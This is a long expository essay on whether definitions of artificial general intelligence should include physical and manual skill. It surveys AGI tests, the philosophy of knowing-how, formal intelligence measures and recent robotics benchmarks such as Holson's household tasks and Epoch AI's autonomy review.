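The table shows how a hypothetical system would do if it could reason, write, remember and see as well as any expert but had no manual skill. Even with the best robot arm in the world, such a system would knock over a cup. The last row adds manual skill as an eleventh ability to the ten equally weighted abilities of Hendrycks and colleagues, who leave out motor skill.

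| Test | How it combines abilities | Result for the imagined system |
|---|---|---|
| Total Turing Test | Conjunction | Fails |
| Coffee test | One task | Fails |
| Metaculus question | Conjunction | Fails because of the car |
| Employment test | Share of jobs | At most four of Nilsson's six examples |
| OECD indicators | Profile | High on most scales, at the bottom on manipulation and robotic intelligence |
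| Hendrycks and colleagues, plus manual skill | Average | 91% |

The 91% is ten full scores out of eleven, so it depends on how finely the abilities are divided. If physical skill were split into grasping, walking and using tools, and the same system could do none of them, it would score ten out of thirteen, or 77%. Whoever writes the list can therefore make physical skill count for more or less in the average by changing how many entries it gets.

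Averages can also make very different machines look alike. Suppose the system reached level 5 on the OECD's other seven scales, setting aside the social scale's physical requirements, and level 1 on the two robot scales. Its average would be 37/9, or about 4.1. A system at level 4 on eight scales and level 5 on the ninth would have the same average, but it could unload a dishwasher. The OECD does not average its scales, and this is a good reason not to.

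Requiring a system to pass every item avoids the problem, but it can let one arbitrary item decide the result. The imagined system could pass every examination in the Metaculus question and still fall short for years because it could not assemble a model Ferrari. At least some humans must be able to do each item, but they need not be the same humans, and few people are excellent at programming, law, medicine and model-making. This strictness is easier to defend in a forecast, where everyone needs to know when the question has been resolved, than in a definition of intelligence.

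Some tests, such as the examination rule in the Metaculus question, require both an average score and a minimum score in each field. If there were ten fields, a system that scored 96% in nine and 60% in the tenth would average 92.4% and still fail because of the low score. A definition of AGI could treat physical skill in the same way, requiring a modest minimum, such as clearing a table, and letting the average decide the rest. It would exclude a system that was helpless with objects without requiring the skill of a surgeon or a roofer.

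### The cat and the qualifier

In July 2026 the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposed a similar minimum. Replying to Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, he argued that no robot is yet as capable as a house cat, and that this makes the "general" in AGI meaningless.

The comparison works because a cat is unimpressive by the usual standards of AI. It can't talk or do sums, yet it gets around a cluttered house, judges its jumps and learns how a new door works. Calling a system "general" does sound odd if it lacks abilities that even a small animal has. But the argument assumes that no robot matches a cat, which is an empirical claim, and that whatever a cat can do belongs to general intelligence, which someone who defines AGI by non-physical tasks will deny. The shortage of capable robots might also be partly due to their bodies, which would make it weaker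 evidence about the intelligence that controls them.

A cat would also fail every test of manipulation described above. It has no hands, so it can't fit a wheel to a model car or make coffee. But it can jump onto a fence, and a robot that can make coffee in any kitchen might not be able to do that. Anyone who adds "physical skill" to a definition therefore has to say which skills, because agility and manual skill don't always occur together.

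Some roboticists add the word "physical" to "AGI" instead of arguing over what "AGI" means. *Physical AI* (October 2026), a survey of the field by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, sets "physical AGI" as the ultimate goal. The team defines this as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that can solve unfamiliar problems in many fields about as well as capable humans. They write that the qualifier "physical" gives the goal its specific meaning.

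The qualifier in "physical AGI" would be redundant if AGI already included physical competence. Anyone who uses the term therefore accepts, at least as a matter of vocabulary, that a system could be an AGI without being a physical one. This team still considers physical competence important, since physical AGI is its goal. The new term is also useful because a company can announce AGI based on office work, and a roboticist can reply that physical AGI hasn't arrived, without either of them misusing a word.

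The Shanghai team also sets a stricter standard for generality than the coffee test or a list of jobs does. They regard the number of tasks as a poor measure of breadth, because many tasks with different names need the same grasp, while a slightly more slippery surface can require quite different control. They also point out that a task may be new to the tester but within the machine's existing abilities. A robot trained in ten thousand kitchens may make coffee in a stranger's house using only skills it already had. That would be useful, but it would not show that the robot could learn new skills when its existing ones were not enough. To test for this, the team would want to know how much extra practice, time and human help the robot needed, and whether it kept what it had learned.

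Their definition of physical AI also includes systems without limbs. They count a system that steers plasma with magnets inside an experimental fusion reactor, because it measures a physical process, acts on it and adjusts to the result. This system has no arms, so it could not pass a test that involves making coffee. A definition of general intelligence that includes physical competence could cover such systems, or it could require the kind of work that people do with their own bodies. Most of the popular tests implicitly require the second.

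### What Astra had not been asked to do

When Brockman and Huang announced AGI in September 2026, the AGI Society compared what was known about GPT-6 Astra with the tests researchers had proposed over the decades. All the results it gave for Astra come from work on a screen. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs.

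The most interesting result here comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions. The player has to explore an unfamiliar environment, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that kept its reasoning between requests. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the median human. The coffee test is useful because it requires dealing with the unfamiliar. Astra did that extremely well in ARC-AGI-3, but without having to handle physical objects. Toby Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures only a specific part of intelligence. He added that there is no single test for AGI yet, and that the word "general" probably means there never will be.

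The AGI Society lists the coffee test, the robot student test and the manual part of Nilsson's employment test among the field's proposals, but Astra had not taken any of them. The Society also mentions research on robots that work in open surroundings and comparisons between the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers, but it has no results for Astra in either area. The painting experiment and the RoboDojo ranking are some evidence of physical skill. However, copying a picture with a robot arm demands much less than finding the filters in an unfamiliar kitchen, as the coffee test requires.

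Another machine's success would not fill these gaps. The same week, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had put it into a form that a computer could check. The Society declined to credit Astra with the discovery, reasoning that abilities spread across several systems do not necessarily belong to any one of them. By the same rule, Astra would not pass the test if another company's robot made the coffee.

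## Whether skilled movement is a form of intelligence

A definition of general intelligence should require a system to make coffee only if making coffee takes some intelligence beyond knowing the recipe. The argument for counting such skills runs like this:

1. General intelligence covers the range of things that people do intelligently.
2. Handling objects skilfully involves learning, prediction and correction, which are marks of intelligence.
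3. A definition that leaves out skilled handling is therefore arbitrary.

People can act intelligently as well as think intelligently, which is the starting point for arguing that skilled movement is a form of intelligence. The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle gave the example of a clown, which *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (Stanley and Krakauer, 2013) also discusses. The clown trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and at exactly the right moment. His cleverness shows in the tumbling itself. But a person can do almost anything intelligently, including digging a trench, and nobody thinks the strength of the digger's back is part of their intelligence. So even if general intelligence covers everything people do intelligently, we still have to decide how much of each activity is the intelligent part.

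Pothos and Widdows (2025) point out in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* that we don't call a person intelligent for learning to walk or ride a bicycle. They regard these as default skills that evolution has given to most members of the species. But we don't call a five-year-old intelligent just for speaking in sentences either, and most definitions of AGI still include language. Hendrycks and colleagues even test whether a system knows what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete. We tend to use the word "intelligent" for abilities in which people differ, but a definition of AGI also has to cover the abilities they share.

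Skilled handling involves learning, prediction and correction. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, people catching a ball move their eyes ahead of it during its flight, although they believe they are watching it the whole time. But learning and correction don't always amount to intelligence. A thermostat corrects a room's temperature. People also adapt their movements to a distortion such as a mirror even when the adaptation goes against what they are trying to do, and Stanley and Krakauer don't count this as acquiring a skill.

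They prefer Aristotle's test of whether a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. An archer can choose to miss, but nobody can choose to digest food badly. The archer's shot is under rational control, which is a better reason to call it intelligent than the fact that it involves learning and correction.

Tan and Jaiswal (2023) argue in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* that it is arbitrary to exclude navigation and motor control from AGI on the grounds that they belong to robotics. By the same reasoning, one could remove vision and language too, until AGI meant only abstract learning, planning and reasoning. One could accept a definition that narrow, but the definitions of Morris and Hendrycks, which leave out physical tasks, both include vision. Defenders of those definitions could reply that language matters more than manual skill because law, history, medicine and most other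 fields depend on it. That is a good reason to give manual skill less weight, but not to exclude it.

Tan and Jaiswal also argue that even an abstract planner has to know what is physically feasible, such as whether a robot will fit under a beam or whether the floor will bear its weight. This shows less than they suggest, because a planner can know what is feasible without having the physical skill to do it. The person who plans jobs at a removals firm, for example, needs to know about doorways and stairs but doesn't have to be able to carry a wardrobe.

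Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to defining AGI by "cognitive tasks" because this seems to exclude physical tasks such as walking. However, they don't think that adding walking would make the definition general. They argue that humans are themselves specialists, good at what they evolved to do and bad at much else, including chess, at which computers easily beat the best human players. If they are right, leaving out movement is only one of many ways in which definitions based on human abilities fail to be general.

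### The case for leaving it out

Opponents reply that intelligence belongs to the controller, and that a robot may fail at a physical task because of its body. They conclude that physical tests measure the wrong thing.

It is reasonable to attribute intelligence to a robot's controller, but the robot's body can reduce what the controller has to do. A soft rubber gripper moulds around an egg, so its controller doesn't need to regulate the pressure as finely as a steel claw's would. A robot's body can therefore contribute to its success as well as its failure.

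Physical tests may still measure intelligence even though a robot's score depends partly on its body. A student with a broken keyboard will also do badly on a written exam, but the exam can be made fairer by replacing the keyboard. Similarly, testers can compare robot controllers fairly by running them in the same body.

If two controllers run the same robot arm and only one keeps spilling the coffee, the fault lies in that controller. Opponents of including physical competence in the definition say that intelligence belongs to the controller, so to exclude skilled movement they would also need to claim that controlling movement is not part of what makes a controller intelligent. The unreliability of robot bodies does not support that claim. Whether the claim is true depends on what kind of thing a skill is, which philosophers have argued about since the 1940s.

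### Knowing how and knowing that

Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. He rejected the view that people act intelligently by first considering the relevant facts and then applying them, because considering facts can itself be done intelligently or stupidly. If every intelligent act required an earlier intelligent act of considering, that earlier act would require another, and nobody could ever start. He also observed that merely telling a stupid player a set of truths would never make the player clever.

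If Ryle is right, a system can recite everything written about carpentry without knowing how to plane a board. A definition of intelligence based only on what a system can state would then miss a class of intelligent behaviour. But Ryle's view does not show that general intelligence requires manual skills. He treated reasoning as a skill too, so a system could have a great deal of know-how without any manual skill.

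In 2001, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson challenged Ryle's regress argument by arguing that people can act on knowledge without first contemplating it. Someone leaving a room, for example, uses the knowledge that the knob opens the door, usually without thinking about it. Stanley and Williamson then argued that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On their account, as Barker (2024) describes it in *Knowing How and Being Able*, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride.

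This looks too easy to satisfy. Suppose Hannah, who has never ridden a bike, watches John cycle past and hears him say truthfully, "This is a way for you to ride a bike." She now knows the right fact but would still fall off if she tried. Stanley and Williamson therefore add that she must grasp the fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means thinking of that way of riding as a rider does, not as a spectator does. Glick (2015) argues in *Practical modes of presentation* that this addition does not solve the problem. Other critics find it obscure or suspect that it reintroduces know-how under another name.

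The philosopher Carlotta Pavese has tried to clarify the idea by comparing it to a computer program, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A program breaks a task down into operations the machine can already carry out. Someone who represents cycling in this way has instructions they can execute, and so has the ability to cycle. On this view, an AI system that has read every cycling manual is in Hannah's position until it can turn what it has read into commands that keep a bicycle upright.

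Stanley and Williamson's view removes one reason for leaving movement out of a definition of intelligence, even though it makes knowledge of facts central. If knowing how to cycle is knowledge in the full sense, nobody can exclude it on the ground that it is merely bodily and not knowledge. Someone could still exclude it as specialised knowledge, as Hendrycks and colleagues exclude a radiologist's training, but that reason would not cover everyday skills such as pouring water or buttoning a shirt.

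Stanley and Krakauer, a philosopher and a neuroscientist, take a position between these two. Their main case is H.M., a man who could not form lasting memories of events after brain surgery for epilepsy. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he didn't remember having done it before. Many neuroscientists concluded that motor skill doesn't depend on knowing facts.

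Stanley and Krakauer point out that H.M. received spoken instructions every time. They find the same pattern in a later study of amnesic patients, whose movements with unfamiliar tools improved from day to day only when someone explained the tool and its use again each day. A tennis player who had to be told at every match what a racket is for would not count as skilled. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that a motor skill combines knowledge, used to select the right action, with motor acuity, their term for the precision and smoothness that come with practice. They argue that healthy people would eventually do better than the patients with the same tools by noticing and remembering which posture worked best.

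The evidence from H.M. supports only part of this. It shows that he needed to know what the task was, as someone sitting a maths exam does, but not that his lines became steadier because he knew more facts. The claim that knowledge goes on improving an expert's skill needs other evidence, which Toner (2014), in *Knowledge of facts mediate "continuous improvement" in elite sport*, looks for among top athletes. Najenson and Fresco (2021), in *The Role of Information in Knowledge-How*, think that both sides still have to explain what practice contributes to knowledge and how knowledge relates to variation in people's movements.

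If Stanley and Krakauer are right, a definition of AGI could count the knowledge in a skill and leave out the motor acuity. A system would get credit for choosing to hold a full cup by its handle, but not for keeping it level. However, Stanley and Krakauer consider motor acuity directly comparable to perceptual acuity, such as noticing that a line is slightly tilted, and regard neither as knowledge. Hendrycks and colleagues count perceptual acuity, since their tests include how quickly a system notices subtle differences between images or sounds. They therefore can't consistently exclude a steady hand on the grounds that steadiness isn't knowledge.

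### The psychologists' list

Hendrycks and colleagues took their ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll. The theory relies on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, if people who are good at remembering digits are usually also good at remembering words, but no better than others at picturing a shape rotated, the two memory tests would be grouped as measures of one ability and the shape test as a measure of another. The theory arranges the results in levels, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities below those. Most major intelligence tests given one-on-one now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

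The theory has more than ten broad abilities in the fuller versions that the psychologist Kevin McGrew has published since 2009, some of them with Joel Schneider. These versions include:

- psychomotor ability, which is moving the fingers, hands and legs with precision, coordination or strength;
- kinaesthetic ability, which is sensing the position and movement of one's own body;
- tactile ability, which is making sense of what one touches.

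McGrew listed all three as tentative, because researchers had studied them much less than reasoning or memory. He also co-wrote Hendrycks's definition, which leaves out all three.

Hendrycks and colleagues justify omitting these three abilities by distinguishing the mind from its actuators. That is a reason to exclude the strength in psychomotor ability, but not the coordination. Weak evidence would be a respectable reason to omit all three, since they are the least studied abilities in the theory and, with equal weights, would make up 3/13 of the score, or about 23%.

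Besides pointer movement, Hendrycks and colleagues test whether a system can keep time with music by playing or humming along, and how fast it can sketch. They may have kept these tests because a system can do all of this without a robot body. If so, they are sorting tasks by the need for special equipment, which is practical for testers but has no counterpart in the theory.

Factor analysis can also reveal only so much about this. Pothos and Widdows note that psychometric theories are meant to explain why people's test scores differ. If every adult could button a shirt equally well, a buttoning test would not point to any ability, because scores would not differ. But a machine that couldn't button a shirt would still lack something that people have. The weak evidence for a tactile ability therefore shows little about how much touch matters to a mind. Leaving out the three abilities is defensible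 because their measures are poorly tested, but the theory does not imply that they lie outside intelligence.

### Two formal measures

Some researchers have tried to define intelligence without a list of human abilities. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed the best-known formula in 2007. In words that Goldfeder and colleagues quote, it measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formula is:

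Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent, meaning the rule by which it chooses each action from everything it has observed so far.
- μ is an environment, which takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards.
- E is the set of environments that count. Legg and Hutter include every environment that a computer program could simulate, provided the total reward never exceeds 1.
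- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with each extra bit, so simple environments count for far more than complicated ones.
- Υ(π), written with the Greek capital upsilon, is the resulting score for universal intelligence.

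The formula has no term for the body. An arm counts as part of the environment because it responds to the agent's commands, so whether skill with an arm matters depends on which environments are in E and how much weight they have.

For example, suppose E contains only a word puzzle with a 10-bit program and a simulated arm with a 20-bit program. One agent earns the full reward of 1 in the puzzle and nothing with the arm. Another earns 0.9 in the puzzle and 1 with the arm. The puzzle has a weight of 1/1,024 and the arm a weight of about 1/1,000,000, so the first agent scores higher, 0.00098 to 0.00088. If the program lengths were swapped, the second agent would score about a thousand times as much as the first.

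Legg and Hutter's choice of E includes both simulated arms and simulated exams, but it doesn't settle how much each should count, because that depends on program length, which varies with the programming language. A language with built-in commands for joints and gravity would shorten the arm's program, and one with built-in grammar would shorten the puzzle's. No one can calculate the score exactly either, because no program can find K for every environment. Goldfeder and colleagues add that no system with finite resources could do well across so many environments. This is a bigger problem for treating the formula as a target than for using it to compare agents.

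In 2019, François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed defining a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a chosen range of tasks. This definition accounts for what the system had built in at the start, how much it practiced, and how different the test was from the practice. If two controllers start with the same built-in knowledge and learn to fold towels equally well, one after twenty attempts and the other after two million, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition. A controller whose programmers had written out every fold in advance would get little or no credit, even if it folded just as well.

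A system with no physical skills today may score no lower on Chollet's measure, provided it could learn them quickly. But someone still has to choose which tasks the measure covers. Chollet concentrates on tasks like those that people can learn, and he accepts that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. People learn to fold towels as well as to solve puzzles, so limiting the measure to human tasks doesn't settle whether it should include physical ones.

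### Becoming paralysed

The most popular argument for leaving movement out is that a person who becomes paralysed loses no intelligence. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, February 2026) used it to defend the claim that large language models already have general intelligence. According to Johnson, a writer at the University of California, Chen and colleagues answered the objection that the models have no body with the example of Stephen Hawking, which the Helen-Hawking model of AGI also uses. They also asked readers to imagine an alien that talks to us only by radio and a brain kept alive in a vat. They concluded that "motor capabilities are separable from general intelligence", as quoted in a reader's comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*.

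Chen and colleagues begin from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but they dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Another reader, Daniel Story, replied that their own definition is based on humans, and that motor control is one of our core cognitive abilities. He is right that they can't reject a requirement merely because it comes from human abilities. But the definition says "almost all", so a system could lack some cognitive abilities and still qualify, and the two sides disagree about whether motor control is cognitive at all.

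The argument from paralysis succeeds against any definition that requires a system to do physical work now with its own body. It doesn't show that a mind could lack every capacity for motor control from the beginning and still be fully general. Hawking learned to walk and write like other children before he fell ill as a young man, so he had the capacity to learn movement and later lost the means to act.

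Philosophers draw the same distinction in the case of a concert pianist who loses her arms. Stanley and Williamson thought she would still know how to play despite losing the ability, and concluded that knowing how to do something differs from being able to do it. Noë (2005), in *Against intellectualism*, replied that someone may be unable to play either because she lacks the ability or because she has it but lacks something needed to use it, such as a piano. He thinks that losing her arms is at first like losing her piano, in that she still has the ability but cannot use it.

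Legg and Hutter's formula fits this distinction well. Paralysis changes the environment, which no longer responds to most of the agent's commands, but it does not change the agent π. Once the set of environments E is fixed, the intelligence score Υ depends only on π, so paralysis would not lower a person's score. A controller that could never learn to use an arm would be a different π, and it would earn little reward in every environment that includes an arm.

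Two facts complicate the reply. As Noë points out, the brain reorganises itself after an amputation, so after many years the pianist may have lost her skill as well as the means to use it. We still wouldn't say that she had become less intelligent. And people paralysed from birth have never learned to handle anything, yet many of them are plainly as intelligent as anyone else. So neither losing a motor skill nor never having had one shows a lack of general intelligence.

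Anyone who wants to count skilled movement as a form of intelligence has to ask what a system could learn with a working body and plenty of practice. A person paralysed from birth never had the chance to find out, but engineers can test an AI system by connecting it to a simulated arm that never breaks or wears out.

Good explanations of a skill wouldn't answer this question. Barker discusses an imaginary ski instructor, Pat, who has trained Olympic skiers in stunts he has never been able to do himself. When researchers described Pat to 190 people, 81% judged that he knew how to perform the stunts but was unable to. Barker argues that Pat knows how one does the stunts, but not how he himself could do them. A language model that gives excellent advice on holding a chisel is in a similar position. Its advice is evidence that it knows how people hold one, but doesn't show whether it could learn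 to hold one itself.

A system could reason as well as any expert but never learn to make a simulated arm touch a ball, however long it practises. (GPT-6 Astra is not such a system, since it managed to paint with a real arm.) Because the arm is simulated, a broken motor or weak gripper can't explain the failure. The system might still be too slow, which engineers could check by pausing the simulation while it works out each movement. If it then succeeds, it can control the arm, but not fast enough to do so in real time.

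If the system fails even then, the important question is whether it would fail at other tasks too. Steering the arm requires sending a command, seeing what happens and using the result to choose a better command. Running an unfamiliar chemical plant or learning a new video game takes the same kind of learning. Will Conner, the reader who quoted the passage about Hawking, suggests that people who demand a body are really asking for the ability to respond adaptively to feedback from one's surroundings. A system that can't do this in any setting lacks an ability that matters well beyond robotics, and even those who would leave physical tasks out of the definition have reason to deny that it is generally intelligent.

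But the system might learn the chemical plant and the video game easily and fail only with arms. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues mention the octopus, which can control its eight arms independently. People can't do that, and we don't consider them less generally intelligent for it. Failing with every kind of arm is a larger gap, since it rules out most manual work, and anyone using a definition that counts physical competence would have to rate the system lower for it. But its reasoning and its ability to learn other things would be intact, much like those of a brilliant person who is extremely clumsy.

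## Why robots lag behind language models, and by how much

Machines often struggle with what people find easy, an observation known as Moravec's paradox after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) illustrates it with two game-playing programs. The computer that beat the world chess champion in the 1990s needed a person to move its pieces, as did AlphaGo when it beat one of the world's best Go players twenty years later.

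The choice between a cognitive-only and an embodied definition of AGI matters in practice because robots lag behind language models. If the two were equally capable, a system that met one definition would usually meet the other.

### Three explanations

Physical Intelligence, a company that trains AI models to control robots, begins its explanation with evolution. Our ancestors faced physical challenges every day but rarely needed advanced mathematics, so human brains handle objects very well and without conscious effort. Because the skill is unconscious, it looks easier than it is, and nobody can write it down. Even an instruction to pick up a knife is useless to a robot that doesn't already know how to hold one. If a long evolutionary history makes a skill hard for machines, we would expect them to learn the oldest skills last.

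Another explanation is that robots have too little data to learn from. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* compares the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) used to train a large language model with the million or so episodes in the largest robot datasets. An episode is a recording of one task from start to finish, so it holds far more information than a token, and comparing the counts overstates the gap. But the internet has little of the data a robot needs. As Physical Intelligence points out, people don't post instructions for moving an arm while scrubbing a greasy pan, because everyone knows how to do it but nobody can explain it. If the shortage of data is the main problem, training on more varied robot data should make a model better at unfamiliar tasks, even with the same motors and sensors.

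Physical trials are also slow and expensive. A language model can attempt a maths problem thousands of times in parallel, but a robot practises in real time, and someone has to put everything back after each attempt. It Can Think's *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* notes that tests of language models don't need this resetting. Simulated practice is cheaper, but Stanford University warns that simulations often fail to reproduce the complexity of real surroundings. If slow, expensive trials are the main problem, robots should do best at skills they can practise in a simulator. Robots trained only on recorded demonstrations, however many, should also remain unreliable until they can practise for themselves.

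All three explanations could be partly true. Evolution may be why people can't describe what their hands do, which would help explain why the data is scarce.

The company Physical Intelligence has some direct evidence that data matters. It fine-tuned two models, giving them extra training on household tasks. One had previously learned from a wide range of other robot tasks, and it succeeded 52% of the time on average. The other, a standard model trained on images and text, never completed a task, so its knowledge from the web did not make up for its lack of experience with robots.

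### Why running is easier than handling things

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, and another of the same model ran it in 8.64 seconds the next day. A year earlier, the fastest robot had taken more than 20 seconds. Usain Bolt's human record is 9.58 seconds (AP, *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly*, 2026). Several robots, including the winner, crashed into a padded barrier after the finish, and staff sprayed the fallen machines with fire extinguishers. Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids’ rapid progress* (2026) reports that robots at such events still struggled with practical tasks such as hammering nails.

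A robot's controller has to predict how the world will respond to each movement. This is fairly simple when the robot is sprinting or dancing, because "the floor doesn't do anything", as Brian Machado, head of the robotics company Bracket Bot, told the newsletter Understanding AI (2026). Handling objects is harder, because a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water all behave differently when a robot picks them up, and it is difficult to model them all in a general way.

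The predictable floor also makes running easier to simulate. Engineers used to write equations for each part of a robot's gait. Now they train a neural network to control the whole body over many simulated trials, then transfer it to the real robot, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) explains. Springier electric motors helped too, because older motors tended to break when the network made a mistake.

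Handling objects also depends on force. People opening a bottle feel it resist and adjust their grip. Most robot models learn which positions to move to, and the videos and demonstrations they learn from leave out many of the signals needed to control force. Robots can get around this by moving slowly. Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, compares it to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do precisely at very low speed. This is partly why Boston Dynamics' humanoid Atlas moves like a gymnast when it touches only the floor, but very slowly when it grasps car parts.

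Softness alone doesn't make an object difficult for a robot to handle. Robots fold towels fairly well, even though a towel can crumple in countless ways. The roboticist Benjie Holson explains in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* that folding a towel takes only simple pinching grips and little force, that the robot can see whether its grip has worked, and that an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. A key is rigid, but using one takes more precision and more force.

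Running is evidence that evolution doesn't fully explain why robots lag. Animals could run long before anyone used a key or a hammer, yet running is the skill at which robots now beat people. The explanation based on trials fits better, because running is easy to practise in simulation. But simulated practice also produces data, so running can't show whether robots mainly lack recorded examples or the chance to practise.

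Legged robots have not mastered all movement, either. Quanta Magazine asked Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics and Scott Kuindersma, formerly of Boston Dynamics, whether their companies' humanoids could handle any staircase or doorway. Hurst replied "Not reliably", and Kuindersma said he didn't think the problem was totally solved.

### Fourteen tasks

In February 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots can do without human control. The review excludes factory arms that repeat a scripted movement and robots that people steer remotely. For each of fourteen tasks, Rivière and Denain took the best robot they could find, whatever its shape, and placed the task on a five-level scale.

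| Level | Meaning | Handling objects | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals | None |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown separate skills, with severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the trash | None |
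| Validated in lab | Robots have shown most of the required skills in controlled settings | Sorting packages; folding laundry; tidying a bedroom | None |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in real settings of limited area or scope | None | Carrying a person through a building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially, with proven value | Picking items in a warehouse | Inspecting things underwater |

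Robots already do all three navigation tasks outside the lab, but only one of the eleven that involve handling objects. Navigation allows larger errors. A robot that is ten centimetres off course can still cross a room, but it will miss a glass if its reach is off by that much.

Furniture assembly is at the bottom of the scale. In the closest demonstration, a robot at Berkeley positioned planks of a single type while a person drove all the screws. Warehouse picking is at the top. Amazon's Vulcan arm moves items as different as books and bags of sweets at close to human speed, and calls for help in the rare cases it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such warehouse robots succeed more than 99% of the time. But Amazon can design its warehouses around the robots, while a robot in a customer's living room has to work with the room as it is.

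Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people to do the same task. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day, and a household robot can work while its owner is out. But the longer hours only partly make up for the slowness. In 20 hours, a robot matches a person's eight-hour shift only if it takes at most 2.5 times as long per task. A package-sorting humanoid from the company Figure took four times as long, so in 20 hours it would do five hours' worth of human work.

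Rivière and Denain identify the main bottleneck as transfer, which means doing a task with objects, places or instructions that were not in the training data. For example, Physical Intelligence's robot opened a door with a key, but it oriented the key correctly without looking at the keyhole. They take this as a sign that it had trained on those particular locks. The laundry results are more encouraging, since a model from the same company folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it had never seen.

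Most of the best results on handling objects come from robot foundation models, which train on broad data and then usually need more training for each task, which can take a lot of data. Google DeepMind used 2,000 demonstrations to teach a robot an easy version of lacing a shoe, and the robot succeeded 70% of the time. On a messier version, it succeeded 40% of the time after 3,000 demonstrations.

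### Holson's household tasks

The 2025 robot games disappointed Holson, who thought people would rather have robots that do chores than robots that kickbox. In September 2025 he published a list of 15 tasks, divided into five events with one task each for bronze, silver and gold. The tasks included folding an inside-out T-shirt, making a peanut butter sandwich, using a key and peeling an orange. A robot had to work without human control and could take up to ten times as long as Holson did.

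He chose tasks just beyond what the standard method could do. In that method, a person guides a robot through a short activity hundreds of times, and a neural network learns to imitate the recordings. He expected the hardest tasks to take a year or more. About three and a half months later, Physical Intelligence showed its robots doing 10 of the 15 tasks. A robot also peeled an orange, but only with a tool, which the rules forbade. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives the total as 11, apparently because it includes the orange.

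Physical Intelligence's model averaged 52% success on these tasks, and the robots completed an average of 72% of the steps. At a 52% success rate, a robot doing three such tasks in a row would finish all three about 14% of the time, assuming failures are independent. Most tasks needed less than nine hours of data. Turning a sock inside out took 176 successful examples, or about eight hours. Understanding AI reports that the robots took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on almost every task.

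Holson had expected the key and peanut butter tasks to require a sense of force, but the robots had only cameras. A camera near the gripper shows the knife bending and the bread squashing, which gives some idea of how hard the robot is pressing. This supports the view that robots can improve a lot with more data and existing sensors. But Carolina Parada, Google DeepMind's head of robotics, told Quanta Magazine that even an internet-sized collection of position data would probably not be enough. The results don't refute her, because the robots are slow and fail half the time.

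The results also show little about transfer to new conditions. Holson told Scientific American that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make the robot fail, and that each step towards generalisation seemed to take about ten times as much data. Even so, the results led him to shorten his estimate for home robots from at least 15 years away to at least six.

In January 2026 he published a harder list, *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. Some of its tasks require speed, such as catching a thrown egg or hammering in a nail. Others require fine control, such as turning to page 67 of a paperback while holding it, and others require long reach, such as putting a cover on a duvet. As of about the start of September, Understanding AI knew of no announced solution to any of them. When Holson published this second list, robots had also not yet done three tasks from the first: going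 through a self-closing push door with a lever handle, hanging up a dress shirt, and peeling an orange without a tool.

### Learning from one demonstration

Two companies announced in August 2026 that their models could learn a new task from a single example, with no further training. This would remove much of the work of teaching a robot, and it is directly relevant to whether robots can apply what they have learned to new tasks.

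Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes testing a robot on ten short tasks, such as opening a jar or taking money out of a wallet. After one demonstration lasting 3 to 12 seconds, the robot succeeded 59% of the time on average. With about 50 demonstrations of each task, or five minutes of data, and very little training, the average rose to 83%. Generalist AI acknowledges that skills learned from one demonstration are more brittle than those learned through training.

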